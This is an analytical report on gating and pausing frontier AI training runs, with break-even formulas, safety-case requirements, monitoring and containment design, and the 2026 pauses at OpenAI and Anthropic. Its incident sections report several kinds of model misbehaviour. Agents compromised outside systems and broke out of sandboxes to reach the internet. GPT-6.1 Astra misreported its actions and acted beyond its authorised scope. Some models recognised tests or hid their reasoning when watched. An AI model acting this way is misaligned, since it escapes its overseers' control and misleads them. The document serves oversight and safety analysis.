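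A pause only adds danger if safety research achieves nothing and the laboratory resumes at its old pace, because the current model stays in use for longer. An early pause could still help a little if computing power kept growing, since the laboratory would then pass through the later, more dangerous stages faster. But this assumes faster progress doesn't make each new model more dangerous.

Gan also asks whether a regulator could promise both a limit on the monthly danger and a maximum delay of 12 months. Without any protection, the danger of operating the final model would be about 57 times the limit, so safety research would have to halve it almost six times. Each halving takes 2.9 months if all the computing power goes to safety research, so reaching the limit would take at least about 17 months. The laboratory has 30 months, the original 18 plus the 12 of delay. If safety research is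 less than 0.57 times as productive as Gan assumes, no plan can keep both promises.

One plan that can keep both promises spends the first 12 months entirely on safety research and then follows the original development path. Because computing power quadruples in a year, development then needs only an eighth of it instead of half, and the rest goes to safety. The plan works if safety research is at least 0.69 times as productive as assumed. At that level, the chance of catastrophe is 8%. Customers receive nothing for 30 months, so they lose 13% of the value they would have received over five years. If the regulator can be sure that safety research is at least as productive as assumed, another plan keeps both promises and reduces that loss to 4.1%.

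These numbers come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, and Gan describes them as judgements, not estimates. To get a figure for how productive safety research is, Gan assumed that a 12-month pause would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 40%, the group's guess at what strict safety rules could achieve. The model isn't evidence that pauses work, because Gan assumed they do. It is more useful for showing that the value of a pause depends on how productive safety research is, which nobody has measured.

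A developer can add this to the break-even rule. Let R be the later harm that extra safety research during the wait would prevent, and W the harm from keeping the lead model in use for longer. Starting early is then better only if

(1 − p)Td > p(L + H) + R − W

In the invented example, the run could waste $300 million but would harm nobody during the overlap, and the chance of a bad result is 30%. The left side is $140 million and the right side is $90 million, so the developer should start early. If R is $70 million and W is $10 million, the right side rises to $150 million and the developer should wait. The developer can count R only if waiting would lead it to do research it would not otherwise do. If its safety team would do the same work whether or not the run began, R is close to zero.

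### Trying something small first

Businesses that buy AI face a related choice. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) compares installing a system throughout the company now, running a limited pilot, and waiting. A company that installs now benefits at once but may be stuck with outdated technology. A company that waits can choose a better system later but will have learned nothing about using one. A pilot costs money and brings no immediate profit, but the company learns skills it can use later.

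In the model, a pilot is better than waiting exactly when the skills it builds are worth more than it costs. Greater uncertainty about future AI makes both waiting and pilots more attractive, because the company can benefit from good developments and ignore bad ones. Faster progress can also justify delaying full installation if the installed system would capture little of the improvement. In one of Tewari's illustrative cases, installing a system that captures 20% of future improvement is worth −0.098 now, compared with 0.117 for a pilot and 0.014 for waiting. If the system captures 80%, installing it now is worth 0.358 and is the best choice.

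For an AI developer, the finding about pilots means that a small experiment is worth running during the overlap if its results will be useful whether the lead model passes or fails. For example, an experiment that improves the software for monitoring training runs would help with any successor. An experiment that only improves a method the evaluation may rule out has much less value.

Other parts of Tewari's model don't transfer to AI developers. The companies in it wait for someone else to improve the technology, but a leading developer has to build its own next AI model, so waiting gets it a test result rather than a better product. Tewari's model also leaves out harm to outsiders. A company's worst outcome is a wasted investment, and greater uncertainty doesn't change the value of installing a system now. That would be wrong for a follow-on run if greater uncertainty meant a larger chance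 of disaster. Tewari works for an investment firm that specialises in AI and discloses that the firm may hold investments affected by the paper's themes. The paper's numbers are illustrative, and no company data support them.

### How far to trust the answer

The developer has to guess p, and its own history will rarely help much. Suppose it has evaluated five similar models and one of the results would have stopped a follow-on run. That suggests a 20% chance, but with so few cases the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5% to 72%, a range that includes both break-even probabilities, 10% and 40%. The new model may also differ from the earlier ones in ways that change p. The developer also can't assume that not knowing p favours waiting. Delaney's *The Impact of Operational Delay on Irreversible Investment under Knightian Uncertainty* finds that when investors don't know the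 probabilities, a delay before a project starts operating can reverse the usual effect of that ignorance on when they should invest.

H is even harder to estimate, partly because most of the harm would fall on other people. A developer that expects to pay for only a tenth of the $1.5 billion of harm in the invented example would set H at $150 million. Its break-even probability would then be 31%, compared with 10% for society as a whole. If the chance of a bad result is between 10% and 31%, starting early is worth it for the developer but not for society.

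The loss from a delay also differs between the company and society. Society loses more than the company if customers would benefit greatly from the next model, and much less if the company would mostly take customers from a rival with an equally good product. A company that includes harm to the public in H should also recalculate d as the loss to society.

Catastrophes add a further problem because even a tiny chance of one can dominate the calculation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a bad result means there was a small chance of a disaster costing $150 billion. The table shows how the break-even probability depends on that chance, with Td still at $200 million and L at $300 million.

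| Chance of the disaster, given a bad result | H | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $150 million | 31% |
| 1% | $1.5 billion | 10% |
| 10% | $15 billion | 1.3% |

Nobody has the evidence to tell a 0.1% chance from a 1% chance for a model that does not exist yet. Published forecasts of an AI catastrophe also vary widely. Gan cites estimates of 25% from one forecasting group and 5 to 10% from surveys of AI researchers, compared with the 75% in the main scenario. These forecasts cover different periods and events, so a developer can't put one of them directly into the formula for a single training run. Because the evidence leaves such a wide range of possible values, a developer that wants to start early can choose numbers that would justify doing so.

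Even so, a rough calculation can show which guesses are worth improving. If the developer thinks p is between 5% and 50%, it can start a step with a break-even probability of 77% and put off one with a break-even probability of 1.3% without a better estimate of p. It should spend its effort on estimating p more precisely for a step with a break-even probability of 31%, which falls within that range.

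The developer can also use the formula to find the value of H at which the two choices are equally good. If it puts p at 20%, Td at $200 million and L at $300 million, that value is $500 million. It then has to judge only whether the likely harm is above or below that amount. Someone who disagrees with the decision can see which number to challenge, and outside experts can estimate that number themselves before the developer knows which answer would suit its schedule.

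If the answer depends on the exact chance of a catastrophe, more arithmetic will not help. The developer can instead set a limit on the danger it will accept, as Gan's regulator does, and use the break-even rule only for runs within that limit. The limit has to apply however valuable the saved weeks are, and before a run begins, the developer needs evidence that the run will stay within it.

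## What must be shown before the next training run starts or continues

A gate is a point that a training run may pass only after the developer has produced specified evidence and someone has accepted it. The developer has to decide in advance what triggers the check, what evidence is needed, who judges it and what happens if it falls short. For example, the developer might test the model each time the amount of computation used in training doubles, require a score below a set level on a cyberattack test, have the head of safety judge the result, and stop the run if the score is too high. A developer that hasn't decided what happens after a bad result will have to argue about it while its chips sit idle and its staff want to continue.

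### When to check

The first public rules, from 2023, tied testing to effective compute, which is the computing power spent on training, adjusted for better methods. If a new method gets the same result from half the computing power, each hour of training with it counts double. OpenAI said it would test for dangerous capabilities at least every time effective compute doubled, and Anthropic every time it grew fourfold. For a model with 16 times the effective compute of its predecessor, OpenAI's rule meant four rounds of tests and Anthropic's meant two.

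Critics objected that a dangerous capability could emerge between two checks. In-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt, emerged fully over a fivefold increase in computing power. Another capability might emerge over only a threefold increase, so a model could pass one of Anthropic's checks and become dangerous well before the next. The time between checks is longest near the end of a run. In a hypothetical 12-week run at a steady pace, with a check at the end, the previous check would come after six weeks under the twofold rule and after three weeks under the fourfold rule. Under the fourfold rule, the developer could therefore be training a dangerous model for up to nine weeks without knowing it.

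Effective compute is also a poor measure of the capabilities RL adds. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) notes that advances in reasoning can unlock new capabilities with less training than before, so a short RL run may change a model more than a long stretch of pretraining.

In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a trigger based on results. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word. If the model gives the tokens that actually come next the probabilities p₁ to p_N, its perplexity is

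exp(−(ln p₁ + … + ln p_N) / N)

A model that always gave the right token a probability of 1/8 would have a perplexity of 8, as if it were guessing among eight equally likely tokens. A lower perplexity means better predictions. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) reports that Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits, set by perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross them until they can understand and monitor AI well enough. He did not say what "well enough" means or who would verify it. Eight days later, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed that the criteria for passing the first limit focus on monitorability, meaning how reliably monitors can detect unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions.

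Perplexity would show the effect of a better pretraining method directly, so nobody would have to estimate how much computing power the method saved. But according to InfoCom, Pachocki concedes that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories and don't reflect the gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't verify OpenAI's published values, because they come from its internal code. A developer could use perplexity as an early warning during pretraining, but would need another trigger for RL.

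### The rule for dangerous capabilities

The *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 sets conditions based on a model's capabilities. OpenAI tracks three kinds: biological and chemical, cyber, and AI self-improvement. Each has a High and a Critical threshold. A model that reaches the High threshold significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or badly injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI must secure such a model during development and have safeguards in place before deploying it. A model that reaches the Critical threshold could create a new kind of threat, so OpenAI must have safeguards in place during development, even if it doesn't plan to release the model.

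The self-improvement threshold matters most to a developer whose current model helps to build the next one. A model is High if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant. It is Critical if it can fully automate AI research. One sign of this would be an AI agent that outperforms human research scientists. Another would be a generation's worth of model progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, or roughly four weeks, sustained for several months. The second sign would come late, because at that rate OpenAI could train about three new generations in the three months it spent confirming the trend.

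If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must, under its own rule, halt development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI writes that standard itself, so the length of the halt depends partly on how strict it chooses to be. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of senior staff, recommends what safeguards a model needs. OpenAI's leaders can accept or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees their decisions.

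The first version of the framework, from 2023, already had separate thresholds for deployment and further training. In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, thezvi welcomed this but warned that even a skilled team of testers can't find everything that internet users will find after a release. Thresholds therefore need a margin below the level that is dangerous. The 2025 version addresses one part of this problem by letting OpenAI use a cautious upper estimate of a model's ability if the model deliberately does badly in tests.

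The halt depends on capability, so a weaker model that deceives its graders would not trigger it. To catch such a model, a developer needs evidence of how the model behaves.

### What a safety case has to show

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a specified activity is acceptably safe. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop as well as to deploy, and counted training as development. According to Anthropic, the argument would ideally put an upper limit on the probability of a catastrophe, and a complete safety case could easily fill hundreds of pages.

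Under a simple test threshold, the developer goes ahead unless a test finds something wrong, whereas a safety case requires it to argue that the run is safe before going ahead. The difference matters most when a test gives no usable result, as happened with METR's time-horizon test of GPT-5.6 Sol. Such an outcome might not stop a run under a simple threshold, but it would leave a safety case incomplete.

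OpenAI published its guidelines on safety cases for RL in late September 2026 and now requires an approved safety case for every research job in which a model works as an agent, as Raj reports. OpenAI divides the technical evidence into alignment, containment and monitoring.

For alignment, the developer first has AI agents and people review the training tasks for flaws that a model could exploit to earn a reward without doing the work. The developer also studies what went wrong in earlier runs, then tests the model's behaviour, including under worst-case conditions. The Indian Express reports that developers should also track how often the model recognises a test, and block the run if that rate reaches a set level. Automated graders should not see the model's step-by-step reasoning. If they rewarded reasoning that looked harmless, the model might learn to hide its plans, and monitors would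 lose one of their best sources of evidence.

To test containment, the developer assumes that alignment might fail. It uses checkpoints from its most advanced runs to attack the sandboxes, the sealed environments where models work, and fixes the weaknesses they find. These attacks need their own safety analysis. The developer also attacks every service the model could reach during training. It repeats these attacks because a more capable checkpoint may escape a sandbox that contained a weaker one.

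OpenAI wants a live monitoring system with high recall, meaning one that catches most of the misaligned actions that occur, even if it also raises more false alarms. Reviewing those false alarms can take a lot of staff time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model attempts a million tasks a day and the monitor raises a false alarm on one in 10,000. Staff would have 100 false alarms to review each day, which would take 50 hours at 30 minutes each. OpenAI therefore has automated investigators examine suspicious activity before people see it.

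Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) gives the time limits that OpenAI set in August. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing. If the alert involves a likely breach of a critical security boundary and staff can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. A model could therefore misbehave for an hour without anyone breaking the rules. The September guidelines add an alert to a person on call and an automatic pause, so that stopping the run does not depend on somebody answering. This safeguard depends on the automatic pause working, which it failed to do in OpenAI's September incident.

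### Who can stop the run

Before a run starts, OpenAI's guidelines call for dissents as a pre-mortem, in which staff imagine that the run has gone wrong and explain why. thezvi writes that the research lead, the Head of Safety and the Chief Scientist must then approve the run. thezvi treats each approval as a potential veto and would also give vetoes to the board and ordinary technical staff, so that the power to stop a run is not held at one level of management.

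Three approvals give much less protection if the approvers tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose, for illustration, that each approver would spot half of all unsafe runs. If they judged independently, together they would spot 87.5%. If they all relied on the same briefing and missed the problems it left out, together they might spot little more than half.

PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026) reports that Mia Glaese, OpenAI's vice-president of research and safety, has overseen the safety teams since July. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said this would give safety work an earlier and more direct role in decisions about models. Bringing safety closer to research may help the Head of Safety learn about a problem sooner, but it also makes it harder to refuse a run that the research side wants.

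The guidelines also list accountability, audits and internal transparency. Accountability requires a named person who answers for the run and for the truth of the evidence, and someone with clear authority to stop the run. In June 2026, before OpenAI published the guidelines, researchers at the University of Oxford and SaferAI examined public disclosures by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind and found no named person or team with the power to pause, restrict or reroute a model, according to Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* (2026). Someone inside each company may well have this power, but outsiders can't hold that person to account.

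OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes how the company counts signs of misalignment across training steps and uses the counts to decide whether to continue, modify or pause a run. The guidelines add the ability to roll back a run, escalation as incidents become more severe, and an investigation of their causes. thezvi would also count an attempt to break a rule as an incident, even if a safeguard blocked it or the model abandoned it for strategic reasons. This would make the test for continuing usefully stricter, because 50 attempts blocked by a sandbox show the developer that the sandbox works and also that the model is misaligned.

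An assessment that Apollo Research agreed to carry out at OpenAI in November 2026 shows what one part of a safety case might have to establish. It concerns subversion, meaning that a model covertly works against its developer's intentions. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the four claims that Apollo will assess:

- Training did not give the model an incentive to subvert.
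- Strong tests do not bring out subversion.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

The claims support one another. If monitors could not detect the reasoning behind subversion, the lack of known attempts during internal use would prove little. The third claim also depends on experience with models that staff already use, so a developer cannot establish it for a follow-on run that has not begun.

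### A new review at each stage

In November 2026 OpenAI described a rule that goes beyond RL. A model needs one safety review before it moves from research to internal deployment, and another before it moves from internal to external deployment. At each stage, reviewers ask whether the combined protections are sufficient for what the model can do and what it can access.

The argument for safety has to change when a model moves from research to internal deployment. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on sandboxes and monitoring because it is less certain of the model's alignment. After internal deployment, IT之家 reports, employees can give the model access to the wider internet, Slack, code repositories and internal infrastructure. Evidence that a sandbox contained the model is then of little use, and OpenAI relies more on alignment, live monitoring and limits built into the surrounding system.

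The review before internal deployment also affects the next training run, because a model that staff use for coding can begin to help build its successor. OpenAI says that its Safety Advisory Group "may" review the decisions, not that it will review each one.

### Gates at Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Business Standard's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* reports that Anthropic will wait 14 days before it uses a new advanced model to help build later ones. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had recommended 60 to 90 days. Fourteen days is longer than most outside testers have had with a new model, but the waiting period ends whether or not anyone has produced evidence. A developer could strengthen the rule by waiting 14 days or until the evaluation is finished, whichever takes longer.

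Anthropic has also made its next pretraining run conditional on its progress on safety and security. It moved the start from November 2026 to January 2027 and will delay the run further if it is not satisfied with that progress. It has not said what level of progress would be enough.

Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026 and removed its earlier pledge to pause. The new version provides for a risk report every three to six months and a roadmap of future safety work. For large advances in capability, it gives vetoes to senior executives, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that chooses some of Anthropic's directors. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi sees all this as a plan rather than a set of commitments, because Anthropic can change it at any time.

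Without warning tests, it is much harder to tell during a training run whether a model is approaching the next safety level. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define the thresholds and warning tests for its fourth safety level before training third-level models. When it released Claude Opus 4 with third-level protections in 2025, it had general thresholds for the fourth level but not the detailed warning tests, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. Anthropic replied that a revision in October 2024 had replaced the original scheme.

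METR's 2025 comparison lists Google DeepMind among the companies that stated conditions for halting development as well as deployment. Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* describes how the company combines automated tests with specialist teams that try to get around a model's safeguards, and reports on advanced capabilities separately from harmful content. These tests could help a developer decide whether a training run should start or continue, but the developer would still have to decide which results stop a run and who gives the order.

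### What the law requires

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, covers some of the risk before release. Help Net Security reports that it requires frontier developers to assess and report the catastrophic risk from using models internally, and to file summaries every quarter. A ten-week training run could start and finish between two summaries, so this requirement would not by itself stop a run in time.

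OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* serves as the safety framework required by California's SB 53 and as the public summary of the one required by the EU code of practice. It has to cover much smaller disasters than OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* does, including any single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage.

Before release, OpenAI tests whether a model has reached a new level of risk and judges whether the risk that remains after safeguards is acceptable, with a margin for error. It has sometimes treated a model as over a threshold only because it could not rule this out. If the remaining risk is acceptable, OpenAI may approve the model for continued development and internal use as well as release. It must also record why the risk is acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would invalidate that reasoning. For example, reasoning that depends on a model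 having no internet access would fail once staff gave it access.

If the risk is too high, OpenAI commits not to deploy the model until it has added enough protection, but it only implies that it would also stop training. It applies these procedures to models it has released and, in some cases, to models it uses internally, where the concern is that a model might get around oversight. Until a follow-on run has produced a usable model, whether it can start or continue therefore depends mostly on the developer's own checks.

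### What a gate can miss

A model that recognises a test can, unexpectedly, behave worse in it than in real use. OpenAI found that models which often reasoned about how they were being tested respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models that scored better in the tests still tended to do better in real use, so the scores were more useful for comparing models than for predicting how often one would misbehave.

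That result may not hold for the next model. As models improve, they become better at spotting unrealistic details, so a test that seemed real to the lead model may look artificial to its successor. A limit on how often the model recognises tests helps, but the developer can most easily count the cases in which the model mentions the test in its reasoning, so a model that recognised tests without mentioning them could pass.

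Evidence from smaller runs, like those OpenAI carried out in August 2026, can also miss rare failures. If n independent attempts produce no failures, we can be about 95% confident that the true failure rate is below 3/n. In a hypothetical small run of 100,000 tasks with no harmful actions, the rate could still be as high as 3 in 100,000, which would mean 300 harmful actions in a full run of 10 million tasks. This estimate also assumes that the model from the larger run behaves like the model from the smaller one. OpenAI warns that evidence from one generation may not be enough for the next.

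Safety cases are harder to make for AI than for aircraft or nuclear plants. An aircraft engineer can test a part thousands of times and then make more to the same design, but a training run is supposed to produce something new. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that the new complexity at each level of capability makes it hard to match the rigour of those industries. The problem is greatest before training. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as an argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context, but at that stage the finished system does not exist and some of its later uses have yet to emerge.

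David Robinson, who helped draft the *Preparedness Framework* and oversaw the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, thinks the company is not careful enough. Gulf News' *OpenAI safety employee quits, calls for nuclear-level AI safeguards* reports that he resigned in 2026 and called for protections like those in aviation and nuclear power, with several layers of oversight to limit the effect of human error. OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. However, a company that pauses training after an incident may still have started the run with too little evidence.

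Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks*, argues that developers set numerical thresholds without rigorous justification and need to be accountable when they wrongly rate a dangerous model as safe. She also warns that several models together might cause a disaster, which testing one model at a time could miss. thezvi is similarly worried about safety cases that rely on a list of risks, since a developer can address every item and still miss a harm nobody thought to include. thezvi also doubts that even the full set of OpenAI's guidelines would make an adequate case for a sufficiently advanced model.

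These objections are reasons to demand more evidence and leave wider margins, but not to start without a gate. Without one, a developer would face the same unknown dangers and also miss the known ones.

### A gate for an invented run

Suppose a developer plans a ten-week RL run that builds on the lead model and lets the new model execute code. It first trains a small pilot model with the same method. The gate applies before the full run starts and again after an eighth, a quarter and half of the planned computing power has been used, so the total doubles between checks during the run. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* starts with preliminary evaluations that need few resources. The developer can do the same at the later checks, adding more demanding tests if the preliminary ones show a marked rise in capability. The numbers here are invented.

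| Evidence | Threshold | Who decides | If it falls short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results so far from the lead model's evaluation | No unresolved fault in any method or data that the run will reuse | Head of safety | Replace the method or data, or wait |
| Capability forecast, then tests of each checkpoint | Critical level ruled out; "unsure" counts as Critical | Safety committee outside the research team | Stop until Critical-level protections are ready |
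| 30,000 test tasks with tools, first on the pilot and later on checkpoints | No serious unauthorised action, including blocked attempts | Head of safety | Find the cause and return to a sound checkpoint |
| Share of those tasks in which the model mentions being tested | Below 20% | Outside assessor | Reject the test results and build more realistic tests |
| Two weeks of attacks on the sandbox by the strongest available model | No serious weakness left unrepaired | Head of security | Repair and repeat before allowing code execution |
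| 200 planted incidents and a practice shutdown | Monitor catches at least 190; run pauses if an alert goes unanswered for 30 minutes | Head of security | Improve monitoring and repeat before allowing code execution |

The run's owner signs the evidence and is responsible for its accuracy, but can't approve the run. Any one decider can stop it. Between checks, an unanswered alert pauses the run automatically, and only the head of safety can restart it.

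Suppose the pilot completes all 30,000 tasks without a serious unauthorised action. That would suggest a failure rate below 1 in 10,000, but the outside assessor rejects the result because in 35% of the tasks the pilot's output includes references to being tested. Better tests will take three weeks, and if each week of delay costs $50 million, the developer loses $150 million. The run's owner can use the time to prepare data or improve the monitor, but the full run does not start until the model has passed the new tests.

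## Training runs held back in 2026

In the second half of 2026, OpenAI stopped RL training twice and cancelled a release, and Anthropic postponed its next pretraining run. Nearly everything known about these decisions comes from the companies. They seldom said how much money the decisions cost and rarely said in advance what would allow them to resume.

### OpenAI's pause in August

OpenAI had two reasons to slow down in August 2026. Its agents had compromised Hugging Face's systems in July, and on 7 August it determined that its unreleased model Astra might have Critical cyber capabilities. It slowed work on Astra and told the White House that it planned to delay the release. *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (Axios, 2026) suggested that this could be the first time a frontier developer had committed to slowing one of its models over cyber risks. On 18 August,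 OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, and that its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. Fortune (2026) called this the first time OpenAI had paused any part of its development over safety.

Much of OpenAI's work continued during the pause, which covered RL. OpenAI did not mention a halt to pretraining in either of its two posts about the pause. Astra jobs that already met the new security standard continued, and OpenAI moved safety and alignment research into its more secure environments before other work. It also tested its safeguards on smaller runs.

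OpenAI restarted that run on 28 August, once its new requirements were in place. It did not give a start date for the hold. If the hold began on 7 August, it lasted three weeks.

The new requirements call for stronger isolation of jobs that run model-written code, and compromising a single job must not be enough to reach the internet. OpenAI also applies its alignment training at more stages of a run. It previously concentrated its monitoring on internal deployments and frontier RL runs, leaving some other tool use unmonitored. It now monitors every RL run and evaluation in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. Detectors read the model's internal activity at each token and pass anything suspicious to slower, more expensive investigators.

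By September OpenAI had also tested Astra in a scenario modelled on the Hugging Face incident. The test gives a model very hard tasks and an opportunity to attack the surrounding systems instead of solving them. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, attempted an attack in 56% of the tests. Astra never did, but that result is less reassuring because Astra often recognised when it was being tested. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026) adds that Astra wrote down much less of its reasoning when it was told that someone was reading it.

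The monitoring may delay training more than the pause. OpenAI estimates the monitoring overhead at 20%, so a developer with a fixed number of chips can do only 83% (100/120) as much monitored work as before. A hypothetical RL run that spent ten weeks on such work would take twelve, a delay as long as OpenAI's two-week pause. The monitoring also slows every later run unless the developer buys more chips. OpenAI says the overhead varies substantially between jobs.

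### The second stop, in September

On 20 September, 23 days after it restarted the large run, OpenAI stopped again, halting training and evaluation of its most capable models. A research model had used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet.

Some news reports, such as NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*, date the incident to 2 September. But The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI's statement that it resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. A pause that began on 2 September would have lasted 29 days.

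The pause covered RL training and internal use of OpenAI's frontier models, but not product launches. Gangwar (2026) reports in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that the company released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna during the pause. OpenAI also kept some agents running because it needed them to attack its own defences.

These agents tried to break out of their sealed environments and found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in how OpenAI had set up its services. OpenAI repaired the flaws, improved its monitoring and shutdown systems, and barred frontier training from the internet. One flaw was in a widely used data-compression tool, whose maintainers have since released a corrected version, so the pause also made other companies' systems safer.

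According to the statement The Tribune quotes, OpenAI found no way for agents to get online that was both easy to use and hidden from its monitoring. This does not rule out a route that takes some effort, or one that the monitors notice only after the model is online.

On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, reported several other weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had patched all those affecting its production safeguards. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the two groups had not verified this, although training had resumed three weeks earlier.

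The September incident is the best available test of what the August pause achieved. The monitor caught the model quickly, but the isolation and the automatic shutdown failed. The agents then found flaws that the August security work had missed. Either OpenAI had restarted too early in August, or its models had since become better at finding flaws. Either way, one round of security work before a restart was not enough.

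### The cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September, while training was still stopped for a different reason, OpenAI cancelled the planned October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and Codex, its coding product. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope and telling users what it had done. The model sometimes misreported its own actions. It also carried on with tasks without asking permission and used outside tools even when this might be unsafe. Jain described the problem without giving scores, so outsiders can't tell how far below the bar the model fell.

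In other ways it was better than GPT-6 Astra. It wrote better, handled complex jobs without help and showed less "model laziness", according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn't be trusted*. These improvements may be connected with the faults. Jain spoke of a trade-off, because OpenAI wants a model that keeps working on hard tasks but also respects its limits. If RL rewards a model mainly for finishing hard tasks, the model may become less lazy but also learn to act without permission or falsely claim success.

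That explanation is plausible, but OpenAI has not confirmed it. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that the company will investigate the root cause and then use RL that rewards the correct behaviour. OpenAI can reuse the base model, so it loses the RL work and the October launch but not the pretraining. But if it starts the new RL runs before it has found the cause, it may train the same faults into the next model.

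The cancellation also came at a bad time commercially. Anthropic launched Claude Sonnet 5.5 the same day, as Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen 'GPT-6.1 Astra' Over Safety Failures* notes, and OpenAI was about to hold its annual developer conference.

Thezvi reports that Sam Altman nevertheless described the cancellation as part of the normal course of business, since the model would not have been good for users. If he is right, safety and commercial interest favoured the same decision, because customers don't want an agent that lies about its work. The cancellation is therefore weak evidence of what OpenAI would do with a model that customers liked but that endangered other people.

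On 1 September OpenAI called GPT-6 Astra its most aligned model to date, but within four weeks it had found that the successor was worse in two important respects. This is evidence that good alignment results may not carry over to the next model, so a developer that starts a follow-on run because the lead model behaves well can't assume that the new model will behave as well.

### Anthropic's delayed pretraining

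When OpenAI announced its August pause, Anthropic said its own guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require one, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Less than two weeks later, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused some training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents, Fortune (2026) reported. The pause applied to its higher-risk RL environments, the simulated settings in which a model practises tasks.

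On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it was moving the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January 2027, a delay of at least six weeks. Dario Amodei said that no security incident or concern prompted the decision and that Anthropic wanted to hold itself to a higher standard, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that Anthropic had already disclosed the delay before the announcement, in the 26 October prospectus for its stock market listing. The company wrote there that it had chosen to delay pretraining for more than a month to better protect its model weights from theft.

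The delay did not depend on the evaluation of any particular model, but Anthropic was also holding back finished models at the time. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models, and UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* reports that it had postponed the full internal deployment of one. Tech Trenches adds that the hold on general release applies to some newer models and will last until Anthropic has better filters against misuse.

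Smaller-scale work continued. Amodei expects it to recover some, but far from all, of the lost time, according to Profile's *Anthropic отложит подготовку новой ИИ-модели минимум на шесть недель*. The next model may therefore arrive less than six weeks late if pretraining begins in January.

Anthropic moved dozens of specialists to safety projects in the months before the announcement and was moving more than 100 others. It found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems and set up isolated computing environments to protect its model weights. Under the break-even rule, this work counts in favour of the delay only if Anthropic would not have done it without the delay. Amodei said the delay let the company put more people on safety, so at least some of the work was probably extra. But Anthropic could have fixed many of the security problems anyway.

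Amodei called six weeks substantial because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Six weeks is between 12% and 23% of that lead over China. A delay also loses more ground when progress is faster. METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, a six-week delay means losing as much progress as a twelve-week delay would have the year before.

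Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, but the rise doesn't show whether investors expected the delay to be expensive. Tech Trenches notes that a large index provider was adding the shares to its indexes that day, which forced some funds to buy them.

### Planned and forced holds

| Case | Reason | Effect on training | Effect on release | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Possible Critical capability and an incident | Stopped some RL | Delayed Astra | Two weeks; largest run until 28 August |
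| OpenAI, September | Incident | Stopped frontier RL | Other launches went ahead | 11 days |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor alignment results | Base model kept for new RL runs | Cancelled | Permanent |
| Anthropic, November | Planned improvements | Postponed pretraining | Paused general release of new frontier models | At least six weeks for pretraining |

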